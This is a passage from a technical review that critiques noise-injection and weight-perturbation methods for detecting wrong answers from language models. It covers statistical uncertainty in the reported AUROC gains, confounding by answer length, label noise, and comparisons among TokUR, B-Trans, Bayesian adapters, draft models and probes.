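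| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

The gain on GSM8K is therefore probably real for this model even if none of the error in the two AUROCs cancels, but its size is uncertain by a few points. On CSQA, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points if the model gets 30% to 50% of the questions wrong. Even if the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gain is about one point, as large as the whole gain for Llama-2-7B. TriviaQA has many more questions, so its standard errors are smaller. If half the answers are wrong, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a single AUROC and, at the same correlation, about 0.3 points for the gain. Most of the TriviaQA gains, though not Phi-3's, would then be small but real.

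A paired bootstrap would replace these guesses with a measurement. It draws 1,319 questions from GSM8K with replacement, computes both AUROC values on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Liu and colleagues could do this with the answers they already have and little extra work.

Agreement across models adds some confidence, but less than the same number of independent results would. All the models answered the same questions, so an unrepresentative set would affect every result.

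### Tuned noise and a fixed temperature

Every gain in the table is positive, but choosing α separately for each model and dataset makes positive gains likely even if adding noise doesn't help. Suppose that Liu and colleagues tried six values of α in each case, that none had a real effect, and that the measured AUROC values varied independently. The best of the six would then beat the result without noise six times out of seven, and all 15 gains would be positive about 10% of the time.

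This problem disappears if the tuning questions are separate from the test questions. All three datasets have training questions that Liu and colleagues could have tuned on, but they do not state which questions they used. The doubt is greatest for CSQA, where they report results on the validation set, which people normally use to choose settings. The gains on CSQA are also small enough that tuning could account for a noticeable part of them.

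Choosing the noise magnitude from labelled answers can't account for most of the gain on GSM8K, where every model improved by at least two points. Liu and colleagues' results with another rule also support this. The rule sets the magnitude from the size of a model's activations rather than from labelled answers, and it raised the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B by 3.41 points.

The table also compares tuned noise with ordinary sampling at a fixed temperature of 0.5. In the trivia example above, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.56 would have had the same effect on the answers as the noise. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from extra randomness of any kind. Tuning the temperature of the ordinary samples as carefully as α, then comparing the best result from each method, would show how much.

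### Different answers count as errors

Noise can change the most frequent answer, so the detectors with and without noise must detect slightly different sets of errors. The change in accuracy reflects only a small part of this difference. If noise turned 50 right answers wrong and 56 wrong answers right, 106 labels would change, but the number of right answers would rise by only six.

The questions whose labels change will mostly be close calls with high entropy, which strongly affect the AUROC. For Llama-2-7B, if a right answer scores higher than 90% of the wrong ones, changing its label to wrong without changing its score raises the AUROC by about 0.2 points. Ten such changes would add about two points without any improvement in the detector.

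For this model, however, noise slightly increased the number of correct answers, and a high-entropy question that changes from wrong to right lowers the AUROC. Relabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the gain of 4.58 points, but the other models could differ.

### Errors in the answer labels

Answers on GSM8K and CSQA are easy to grade because each is a number or a letter. TriviaQA answers are free text, so a program has to check whether they match the answer key. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared such programs with human judgements of 900 answers, a third of them to TriviaQA questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

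Two people agreed at 0.81 on a subset of the answers. Agreement with the human labels was only 0.35 to 0.47 for word overlap, measured with ROUGE-L, and 0.32 to 0.49 for a similarity score based on embeddings. Language models acting as judges could do much better, but their results depended on the instructions. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations when told to check whether the reference answer supported everything in the reply, and 40 when told to look for factual errors instead.

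The difference comes mainly from correct answers with extra details. If the key is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the extra fact is true but isn't in the key. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such details from a set of replies, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This error probably affects Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA results less, because the ten examples in their prompt encourage short answers.

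Random labelling errors would, if anything, make the gain from noise injection look smaller. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flipping 15% of the labels at random shrinks every AUROC's distance from 50 by 30%, so a true gain of 1.5 points would appear as about 1.05. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that random flips make scores too low, because they put errors into easy cases that a detector would otherwise get right. Real labelling errors tend to follow a pattern, which could bias a comparison in either direction. For example, if noise made some answers longer, a labelling program that penalises long answers would mark more of them wrong.

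### Clues in the question and the prompt

A detector can also score well without measuring uncertainty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that part of the performance reported for hallucination detectors comes from the question alone. Some questions are recognisably hard, so a program can predict errors on them without any information about what the model knows. They warn that such success doesn't carry over to new domains or practical use.

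On GSM8K, the number of steps is an obvious clue to whether an answer is wrong, because problems with more steps are harder. Their solutions are also longer, which gives noise more chances to change the result. Noise might therefore raise the AUROC partly by making entropy a better measure of length. Comparing the AUROC with and without noise among questions with solutions of similar length could test this.

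Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a more serious flaw in other benchmarks. Four of the six datasets they examined put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 98% without using a language model's internal states. Their own detector, a classifier trained on those states, scored 96% on HaluEval but only 62% when the model wrote its answers freely. Liu and colleagues avoid this flaw by having models write their own answers and using the answer key only to mark them.

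### Larger models and replications

The six models date from 2023 and 2024. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these results. No one appears to have published tests of this method on models with more than 13 billion weights, or on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The survey by Ou and colleagues lists nearly a hundred uncertainty methods, including several that vary a model's parameters without further training, but it omits noise injection.

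*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tested a related method on GSM8K and a set of logic problems, with models including Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It found that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both help to predict errors. This supports the idea behind noise injection on newer models, but the study trained classifiers on signals from a single greedy answer per question.

Ou and colleagues found that larger models have lower uncertainty scores under all the methods they could compare. More questions would then get ten identical answers, and answer entropy can't rank those questions against each other. A direct test is needed to tell whether noise would be especially useful for larger models, by making some of those answers vary, or have little effect because the models are too confident for noise to change their answers.

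Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results are less encouraging for repeated sampling in general. They ran SelfCheckGPT-NLI with ten samples on twelve models with up to 72 billation weights, including two reasoning models. Its average AUROC was 54% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 56% on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states averaged 88% on HaluBench. But they used exactly 250 correct and 250 false answers from HaluBench, which suggests that they scored all twelve models on the same ready-made answers. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether disagreement between samples reveals a model's own errors.

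For reasoning models, a strong alternative to more varied samples is to combine the agreement among answers with the model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on three such models and 17 tasks. With only two samples, it raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and it outperformed either signal alone even when that signal had many more samples. The benefit was greatest in mathematics, where noise injection also helped most. A useful test on current models would therefore add noise to this combination and measure any further gain.

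Such a test would need harder questions than GSM8K's. A model that solves 97% of GSM8K's test problems makes only about 40 errors. With so few errors, an AUROC of 80% would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, almost as large as the average gain Liu and colleagues measured.

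## Perturbing attention weights, adapters or normalisation layers

Noise can also help to judge an answer that the unmodified model has already written. Liu and colleagues have each noisy copy of the model write its own answer, then measure how much the answers differ, which takes ten full generations. It takes less computation to let the unmodified model write one answer, run a few noisy copies over that text, and record how much their token probabilities differ. This can show which parts of a solution are uncertain, but not what a noisy copy would have answered.

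Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, built a detector of this kind for mathematical reasoning. They report much larger gains over noise-free methods than Liu and colleagues do. Most of the gain comes from summing uncertainty over tokens, which gives long answers high uncertainty scores.

### Scoring a finished answer with noisy attention

An attention block uses one matrix to compute a query from each token's state and another to compute a key. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the token takes from it. TokUR adds noise to both matrices in every layer, so each noisy copy of the model weighs the parts of the text slightly differently. Liu and colleagues instead add noise directly to the state.

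For each of these matrices W₀, TokUR computes the singular value decomposition,

$$W_0 = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top.$$

The columns of U are directions in the matrix's output, at right angles to each other. The numbers in d measure how strongly the matrix can write in each direction. TokUR takes the eight columns with the largest values, calls them U′, and sets

$$W = W_0 + U'\varepsilon^\top, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

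with σ = 0.1. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 32,768 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Choosing the strongest directions also keeps the noise small relative to what the matrix already writes there.

For an input h, the noise adds U′(εᵀh) to the output. Two tokens with similar states therefore get similar disturbances, and two with very different states get nearly independent ones. Noise in a bias would disturb every token in the same way, whatever its state.

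The unmodified model first writes an answer. TokUR then computes the next-token probabilities at every position of that answer with M noisy copies, where M is usually 2. If p̄ is the average of their distributions at token t, the three scores are

$$\text{total}_t = H[\bar p_t], \qquad \text{aleatoric}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_{t,m}], \qquad \text{epistemic}_t = \text{total}_t - \text{aleatoric}_t.$$

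This is the usual entropy decomposition, applied to one token at a time. If one copy gives the next digit a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.7, and both give the remaining probability to the same alternative, the total uncertainty is 0.500 nats, of which 0.468 is aleatoric and 0.032 epistemic. TokUR sums each score over all the tokens to score the answer.

The token scores can help locate a mistake within an answer, while answer entropy can only flag the question as a whole. In one GSM8K problem, two people earn $9,600 and $7,200, and the question asks for the difference. The model subtracted the larger number from the smaller. Its uncertainty rose sharply at the reversed subtraction and again at the minus sign in the final answer.

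### Results in mathematics and elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested TokUR on GSM8K, the 500 competition problems of MATH500, and 5,000 harder problems from DeepScaleR. They compared it with scores computed without added noise, including Self-Certainty, which measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform, and DeepConf, which uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

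| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, averaged over tokens | 55.36 | 72.21 | 52.82 |
| Self-Certainty | 76.41 | 80.60 | 76.72 |
| DeepConf | 71.86 | 83.30 | 73.05 |
| TokUR, total | 82.47 | 81.01 | 85.33 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 82.43 | 80.97 | 85.31 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 82.86 | 78.31 | 84.92 |

TokUR leads clearly on the two harder sets. On GSM8K, DeepConf beats all three TokUR scores, and Self-Certainty beats the epistemic one. The model answers 86% of these 1,300 questions correctly, which leaves only about 190 errors to detect. Each AUROC therefore has a standard error of about two points by the Hanley–McNeil formula. The questions also come from GSM8K's training split, which may have been in the models' training data.

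With Qwen2.5-3B, the epistemic score did worse than the aleatoric score, reaching 78.96 against 82.55 on MATH500 and 70.75 against 78.81 on GSM8K. If the noise revealed errors that ordinary token probabilities miss, this should show in the epistemic score.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether TokUR's uncertainty scores reflect more than the difficulty of the question. They sorted 5,500 questions into eleven levels by how often another model failed them. Within every level, wrong answers had higher average uncertainty than right ones. The AUROC stayed above 50% but tended to fall as the questions got harder.

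They also tested Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of logic puzzle and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On the puzzles, the best TokUR score reached an AUROC between 60 and 72, while no noise-free score exceeded 51. On HumanEval, TokUR's 63.15 was close to DeepConf's 63.60.

FactScore comes closest to measuring factual hallucination, because it breaks generated texts into single facts and checks each one. Overall, 52.4% of the facts were correct. This rose to 61.5% in the half of the responses with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, so selecting responses by epistemic uncertainty was worse than keeping them all.

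### Summed scores and answer length

Zhang and colleagues sum uncertainty over tokens, so a 400-token solution gets twice the score of a 200-token solution with the same average uncertainty. They prove that this sum is an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty about the question, because the entropy of a whole text is the expected sum of the entropies of its tokens. The proof assumes that the answer is sampled at random, so it doesn't cover greedy answers. The entropy also includes uncertainty about harmless choices of wording.

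In their appendix, they measure how much length contributes with a control that ignores the model's probabilities and treats longer answers as less reliable. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 76.27 | 65.69 | 78.74 |
| Log-probability, averaged | 55.41 | 69.01 | 53.84 |
| Log-probability, summed | 79.38 | 73.67 | 82.62 |
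| Entropy without noise, averaged | 57.08 | 71.21 | 56.09 |
| TokUR aleatoric, averaged | 56.95 | 70.90 | 56.02 |
| TokUR aleatoric, summed | 80.61 | 75.03 | 83.52 |
| TokUR epistemic, averaged | 61.64 | 65.98 | 62.10 |
| TokUR epistemic, summed | 79.74 | 71.79 | 82.87 |

On the two harder sets, answer length alone comes within about five points of the best TokUR score. Averaging instead of summing lowers the aleatoric score by more than 20 points. The main comparison uses summed scores for TokUR but averaged scores for other methods, and much of TokUR's apparent advantage comes from this difference. The summed log-probability of the answer, which the model already computes as it writes, comes within 1.4 points of TokUR's total score on all three sets, and within 1.2 for the 8-billion-weight model.

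Even this small remaining gain probably doesn't come from noise. The averaged aleatoric score is within about 0.3 points of the unmodified model's averaged entropy on every set. Summing that entropy would very likely give nearly the same result as summing the aleatoric score, though Zhang and colleagues do not report that sum.

Length is a legitimate clue if long solutions are wrong more often. But a detector that relies on it will flag a careful, correct solution because it is long, and an instruction to be brief will lower every score without making the answers more reliable. The tests on logic puzzles and FactScore did not control for length. On the puzzles, averaged log-probability scored below 50, as length-dependent scores can when they rank answers in the wrong order, so part of TokUR's lead there may also come from summing.

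### Why the aleatoric and epistemic scores agree

Similar AUROC values could mean that the two scores find different errors equally well, or that they find the same ones. The mathematics suggests a large overlap. Take a token with two plausible continuations, one with probability p, and let the noise change the difference between their logits with variance s². For small noise,

$$\text{epistemic} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2.$$

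The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same noise gives the token at p = 0.6 an epistemic score 24 times as high. Its entropy is also 12 times as high. If s² were the same at every token, the epistemic score would depend only on p, which the unmodified model already provides. The score therefore adds information only if noise moves the logits more at some tokens than at others.

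Averaging the scores over tokens removes the direct effect of length. The averaged epistemic score then beats the aleatoric one by 4.7 points on MATH500 and 6.1 on DeepScaleR, but trails it by 4.9 on GSM8K. Self-Certainty, which also averages over tokens but uses no noise, reaches 71.17 on MATH500, against 61.64 for the epistemic score.

Choosing among several answers to one question is a cleaner test, because the question's difficulty affects all the candidates equally. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each MATH500 question from Llama-3.1-8B, scored them with length-normalised measures, and kept the best-scoring tenth. Accuracy was 52.4% with the epistemic score, 51.2% with the aleatoric score and 50.9% with log-probability. The epistemic score also came first with the smaller model, at 28.3% against 27.1% and 26.4%. These gains are consistent across the two models, but they are only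 about as large as the variation between repeated draws.

Raising the temperature increased the aleatoric score but hardly changed the epistemic one, so the two scores respond to different things. They still mostly flag the same answers. Testing a detector that combines them, or listing the errors that only one catches, would show how much each adds.

### New noise for each token or one draw per answer

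In TokUR, Zhang and colleagues draw new noise for every token. They call sharing one draw across tokens incompatible with token-by-token decoding, although Liu and colleagues decode token by token with a shared draw. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods for selecting among MATH500 answers with Llama-3.2-1B, and new noise for each token gave higher accuracy with all three scores.

Yang and Zhang found the opposite when noisy models wrote the solutions. Redrawing the noise lowered accuracy by six points and reduced the average similarity between consecutive steps from 0.58 to 0.42. These results are compatible. When a noisy model writes, each disturbed token affects the ones after it, so changing the model mid-solution can introduce errors. TokUR uses noise only to score text that the unmodified model has already written, so the noise can't change the solution.

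With two noisy copies, redrawing the noise at each token gives a more reliable score for the whole answer than keeping it fixed. At a token with two plausible continuations, the epistemic estimate depends on the squared difference between two random logit shifts, which has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. If redrawing makes the errors at 200 similar tokens independent, the relative error of their sum falls to about 10%. If one pair of draws is used for the whole answer, the errors are correlated and cancel less. With ten or twenty fixed copies, the advantage of redrawing might disappear.

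Redrawing also counts the same doubt repeatedly. Suppose again that two models are equally plausible, one always writing "A A" and the other "B B", and that the answer is "A A". With a new choice of model at each token, the epistemic score is ln 2 twice, or 1.386 nats. But the first A already shows which model is writing, so the second token should add nothing and the correct total is 0.693. Keeping the noise fixed does not remove the double counting by itself. The copies must also be reweighted by how probable they made the earlier tokens:

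$$w_m \propto \prod_{s<t} p_m(y_s \mid y_{<s}, x).$$

Without these weights, the same uncertainty recurring in a long solution raises the score each time, which is another way that length affects the score.

The practical rule is to keep the noise fixed when noisy models generate the answers, and to redraw it when a few noisy copies of the model score an existing answer. The evidence for redrawing comes only from answer selection with one small model, so it is worth testing both options when using TokUR to detect errors.

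### An offset in every normalisation layer

Yang and Zhang designed their method, B-Trans, to make answers more varied. It adds a random vector z after each normalisation layer,

$$y = \text{Norm}(x) + z, \qquad z \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

and keeps it fixed for one answer. Like Liu and colleagues' noise, z acts as a bias that the released model doesn't have, but it enters at a different point. Normalisation takes place at the entrance to each attention and MLP block, so the offset changes what the block computes and reaches the running state only through the block's output. Noise on the MLP output goes into that state directly.

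B-Trans adds its noise after rescaling, when the state has roughly the same size in every layer apart from learned scale factors. A single value of σ should therefore be less likely to be too strong for the lower layers or too weak for the upper ones.

Storing the offsets takes less than a megabyte per answer. Yang and Zhang estimate that storing a fixed dropout mask at the same precision as the weights would take about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

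The B-Trans experiments measured variety and learning, so they don't show whether the method detects errors. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, one sampled answer was about as accurate with the offsets as without. As more answers were sampled, the chance that at least one was correct rose faster with the offsets. B-Trans is therefore a plausible source of answers for an entropy detector, since it adds variety without an obvious loss of accuracy. But some of that variety could be guessing. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and 16 random guesses among ten options include the right one 81% of the time.

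In reinforcement learning, Yang and Zhang used the sampled models to produce groups of 16 trial solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training rose from 51.5% to 55.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 34.0% to 37.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Varied solutions help in training because the training program can check each one and reward the good ones. Error detection needs answers to vary more on questions the model gets wrong, which these results don't test.

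### Weight noise in robot controllers

The cleanest comparison between varying the model and varying its output comes from robotics. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They added low-rank noise to the last matrix of the MLP blocks, the same block whose output Liu and colleagues disturb:

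$$W = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A B^\top,$$

where A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each and d_in is the length of the input. The disturbance is proportional to the length of the input vector, so this noise keeps a property of weight uncertainty that noise in a bias loses.

Each noisy copy keeps its noise for a whole attempt at a task. The unmodified network controls the robot, and the failure score is the variance of the movements that it and four noisy copies propose. For the noisy copies, Lee and Har held the sampling randomness constant, so only the weights varied. The alternative computed the same variance from five random samples from the unmodified network.

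In 6,000 simulated attempts across twelve changed environments, weight noise had an average AUROC of 86.6%, against 81.4% for sampling, and scored higher in all twelve. Using a single noisy copy alongside the unmodified network gave 85.2%. With a real robot arm and a cup of an unfamiliar colour, weight noise scored 86.2% and sampling 80.3%. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 94.8% on this test, but there were only 20 failures, so the order could easily change in a larger test.

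These results support the idea that comparing nearby models reveals errors that repeated sampling from one model misses, especially in situations unlike the training data. They don't carry over directly to text, because movements are continuous and even a slight disagreement between models increases the variance, while a slight change in token probabilities often leaves the answer unchanged.

Lee and Har also show that the best noise level, σ, can vary widely. In simulation, it was 0.6 for one network and 0.05 for another. After they fine-tuned the first network for the real robot, its best σ was 0.1, and at 0.3 the detector did worse than chance.

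### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

A method for fine-tuned models offers a way to choose the width without looking at detection results. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start from a trained adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. They turn A into a Gaussian distribution centered on its trained values and look for the widest one that does little harm:

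$$\max \sigma \quad \text{such that} \quad \big|\,\ell(\sigma) - \ell(0)\,\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Here ℓ is the average loss on a small "anchor" dataset, and the tolerance ε is typically 0.3% of the original loss. A binary search finds σ. The anchor data can be part of the adapter's training set, or unlabelled questions with the model's own answers as labels. At test time, the method averages the predictions of ten sampled adapters.

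Adding plain random noise to A would have uneven effects, because B amplifies some directions more than others. Shi and colleagues therefore decompose B as U diag(d)Vᵀ and divide the noise in each direction by the corresponding entry of d. The full weight matrix then changes by Uεᵀ, which has equal spread in every direction of U. Zhang and colleagues use this form of noise in TokUR, but take the directions from the original weights and set σ by hand.

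The search is close to variational inference. Widening a Gaussian that is narrower than the prior reduces the penalty for departing from the prior but, near the trained weights, worsens the fit. The widest Gaussian that keeps the loss within the tolerance is therefore also the best trade-off between fit and penalty for some relative weight on the penalty. Shi and colleagues prove this equivalence assuming that the loss curves upwards around zero noise.

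Someone still has to choose ε, but a 0.3% rise in loss means about the same thing in different networks, whereas an α of 0.05 can be harmless in one and ruin another. The search doesn't require adapters, so one could also raise Liu and colleagues' α until the loss on ordinary text had grown by a fixed percentage. The text supplies the correct next tokens, so this would need no answer key, and one setting would work for every benchmark.

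Bayesian adapters are the natural method to try first on a model that already has an adapter. The evidence for them is weaker for long answers, because researchers have mainly tested them on multiple-choice questions.

### Small draft models as a stand-in for an ensemble

Some systems speed up a large language model with a small one, the draft model, which proposes several tokens for the large model to check in one pass. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several draft models as a cheap ensemble. If q₁ to q_K are their predictions, q̄ is the average and p is the large model's average prediction under noise, then

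$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The left side is their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On the right, disagreement among the drafts and the distance between the drafts and the large model each add to it.

Park and colleagues trained six copies of a small model on different parts of a set of answers written by Llama-3.1-8B to obtain drafts that differ. They trained another model to imitate the large model's average prediction under noise, so that computing p takes a single run. They try to reproduce the uncertainty obtained from three copies of the large model with low-rank Gaussian noise added to their weights, so the drafts imitate the effects of weight noise, including any errors in the resulting uncertainty estimates.

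Training the drafts cut the error in reproducing the noise-based uncertainty from 0.327 to 0.204, but it didn't improve detection of wrong answers. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 78.39 with trained 3-billion-weight drafts, 78.53 with untrained ones and 78.23 with TokUR. Perhaps the distance between a small model and a large one already contains most of the useful signal, in which case an off-the-shelf small model would be enough.

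The method also reduces computation less than the paper's description of its inference overhead as "negligible" suggests. Park and colleagues count three runs of the 8-billion-weight model for TokUR, or 24 billion weights. Six 3-billion-weight drafts and one run of the large model total 26 billion. With 1-billion-weight drafts, the total is 14 billion, 42% less than for TokUR, and the AUROC is 77.81. The method makes most sense in systems that already run draft models for speed, and those drafts are worth trying without extra training first.

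### Classifiers trained on noisy states

Noise can also be useful during training only. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states and predicts whether its answer is correct. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, train one on states from three layers, using questions with known answers. They disturb the inputs by changing words in the text and by adding Gaussian noise to the states, and they penalise the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance δ grows:

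$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correctness}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V(h,\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right)\right],$$

where V is the probe's confidence in the answer. The name comes from Lyapunov's theory of stability, in which a system is stable if small disturbances don't carry it away from its resting point.

Luan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't be compared with AUROC because it depends on how common correct answers are. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, their probe scored 86.46, an ordinary probe 78.82 and the model's average token probability 70.72. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gain over an ordinary probe was only 0.74 points.

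Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that noise is not the main reason for the gain. Without perturbed training data, the score on TriviaQA fell by 4.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.7 for Llama-2-7B, and rose slightly for the other two models. Using one layer instead of three lowered the score by 4.2 points on average. Removing the penalty but keeping the perturbed data also lowered it by 4.2 points, so the perturbed data seem to hurt performance when used without the penalty.

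A trained probe needs only the states from an ordinary run, so it takes much less compute than generating ten answers. It can also, in principle, catch an error that the model repeats every time, because it learns from labels instead of from disagreement between answers. But it does worse on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. A probe for Llama-3-8B trained on TriviaQA scored 67.65 on questions about conversations, while one trained on that kind of question scored 81.28. The TriviaQA probe still beat the token-probability score, which got 50.35.

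### Choosing a method

All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal states, so a customer who sees only text has to resample answers or reword the question instead. With access, these methods should outperform two baselines that need almost no extra computation, the answer's summed log-probability and its length. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their method with Liu and colleagues', and the two papers label errors differently, so we can't tell from their AUROC values which kind of noise is better.

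| Method | What varies | What it needs | Cost per question | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on MLP outputs | One random vector, fixed for each answer | A tuned noise magnitude and answers that a program can compare | Ten full answers | Final answers are short and extra answers are affordable |
| TokUR | Query and key matrices | A noise strength and a control for length | One answer and two noisy scoring runs | A user needs to find the doubtful step in one long solution |
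| B-Trans | An offset after each normalisation layer | A noise strength | One full answer per sampled model | The aim is variety or exploration, since its value for detection is unknown |
| Low-rank noise on MLP weights | The last matrix of MLP blocks | Examples of failures to set the strength | Four extra runs per decision | The output is continuous, as in robot control |
| Training-free Bayesianization | The weights of an adapter | A trained adapter and a small anchor dataset | Ten runs, after one search for the width | The model is already fine-tuned and the task is multiple choice |
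| Draft models | Several small models | Answers from the large model, if the drafts are to be trained | Six small runs and one large one | The system already uses draft models |
| Lyapunov probes | Input text and internal states, during training only | Labelled answers for each model and kind of question | One small classifier | Traffic is heavy and the questions resemble the labelled ones |

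## Which wrong answers noise reveals and which it misses

Token sampling depends only on the released model's probabilities, while noise injection also depends on how easily those probabilities change when the weights or activations change. Noise injection can therefore distinguish between two questions even when the released model gives its answers to both the same probability.

### Two questions with the same probabilities

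Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and the top answer leads the other by 2 logits on both. Noise shifts this lead by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits on question 1 and 2 logits on question 2. Under greedy decoding, the answer flips whenever noise lowers the lead by more than 2 logits, which is four standard deviations on question 1 but only one on question 2. If the shifts are Gaussian, the answer flips about 0.003% of the time on question 1 and 16% of the time on question 2.

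| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's share, token sampling at T = 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Rival's share, noise with greedy decoding | 0.003% | 16% |
| Rival's share, noise and token sampling | 2.8% | 18% |
| Chance that ten answers disagree, token sampling only | 17% | 17% |
| Chance that ten answers disagree, noise and token sampling | 25% | 86% |

No token sampling temperature can do this. At a temperature of about 1.3, sampling would also pick the rival 18% of the time on question 2, but it would pick the rival just as often on question 1.

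The separation helps detect errors only if the model is wrong more often on questions like the second. The derivation of the noise doesn't guarantee this, but it is plausible, since a fact that appeared often in the training text may have support from many parts of the network, while a guess may depend on a few features that noise can easily disrupt.

### Noise as the only source of variation

Liu and colleagues tested noise by itself on GSM8K. They used greedy decoding, added noise from U(0, 0.07) to layers 20 to 32, and measured the entropy of the answers to each question. Questions the model got wrong tended to have higher entropy than questions it got right. They report histograms but no AUROC, so the result can't be compared directly with the results for token sampling.

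The experiment shows that noise alone provides some information about errors, but not that this information is new. If the noise changed the top answer's lead by a similar amount on every question, it would mainly flip answers with small leads, which can already be identified from the unmodified model's token probabilities. The same concern applies to TokUR's epistemic score.

Liu and colleagues measured each question's entropy under token sampling alone and under noise alone, and found a correlation of 0.58 between the two. A linear fit would account for only about a third of the variance, so noise may respond to something that token sampling misses.

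Some of the disagreement between the two methods is measurement error. An entropy computed from ten answers would change if the model answered again, and this lowers the correlation between any two such measurements. If, for each method, entropies from two separate sets of ten answers correlated at 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.58 between the methods would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.83. Researchers could measure this error by collecting more answers per question and comparing the entropies of two halves. A low correlation also does not show that the part unique to noise predicts errors, since that part might consist of harmless changes.

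The temperature experiments give better evidence that noise does more than add randomness. Liu and colleagues varied temperature and noise magnitude together. Without noise, detection levelled off between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 still improved it. If noise only made answers more random, it should have helped little at that temperature.

Temperature therefore probably could not replace noise entirely, although a better-tuned temperature might have produced part of the gain in the main results.

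A more precise test would group questions by their entropy under token sampling, or by the probability of the top answer, and check within each group whether noise changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Going by the flip example, it should. If the difference disappeared within the groups, the effect of noise would just be an indirect measure of the top answer's lead over the alternatives.

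### Calculating the effect of weight noise

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) present the most direct challenge to the method in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They calculate how much small random changes to the weights would alter an answer's probability, without actually adding noise. On trivia questions, the resulting score detected errors barely better than chance.

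Let p(ω) be the probability that a network with weights ω gives to an answer, and let g be its gradient at the released weights ω̂. The gradient has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which p changes as that weight changes. For small changes,

$$p(\omega) \approx p(\hat\omega) + g^\top(\omega-\hat\omega), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p(\omega)] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. If every weight gets independent noise with the same variance σ², this reduces to

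$$\mathrm{Var}[p(\omega)] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_i g_i^2 = \sigma^2\|g\|^2.$$

The factor σ² is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore use the squared gradient norm, ‖g‖², as their epistemic score. Computing this score takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses. This took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 3 to 11 seconds for the methods that sample extra answers.

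The score contains the quantity that matters in the flip example. With two possible answers and a lead of Δ logits,

$$\|g\|^2 = \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\|\nabla\Delta\|^2.$$

The first factor depends only on the released model's probabilities. The second is proportional to the variance of the lead under small noise. That variance is 16 times as large on question 2 as on question 1, so the score would separate the two questions.

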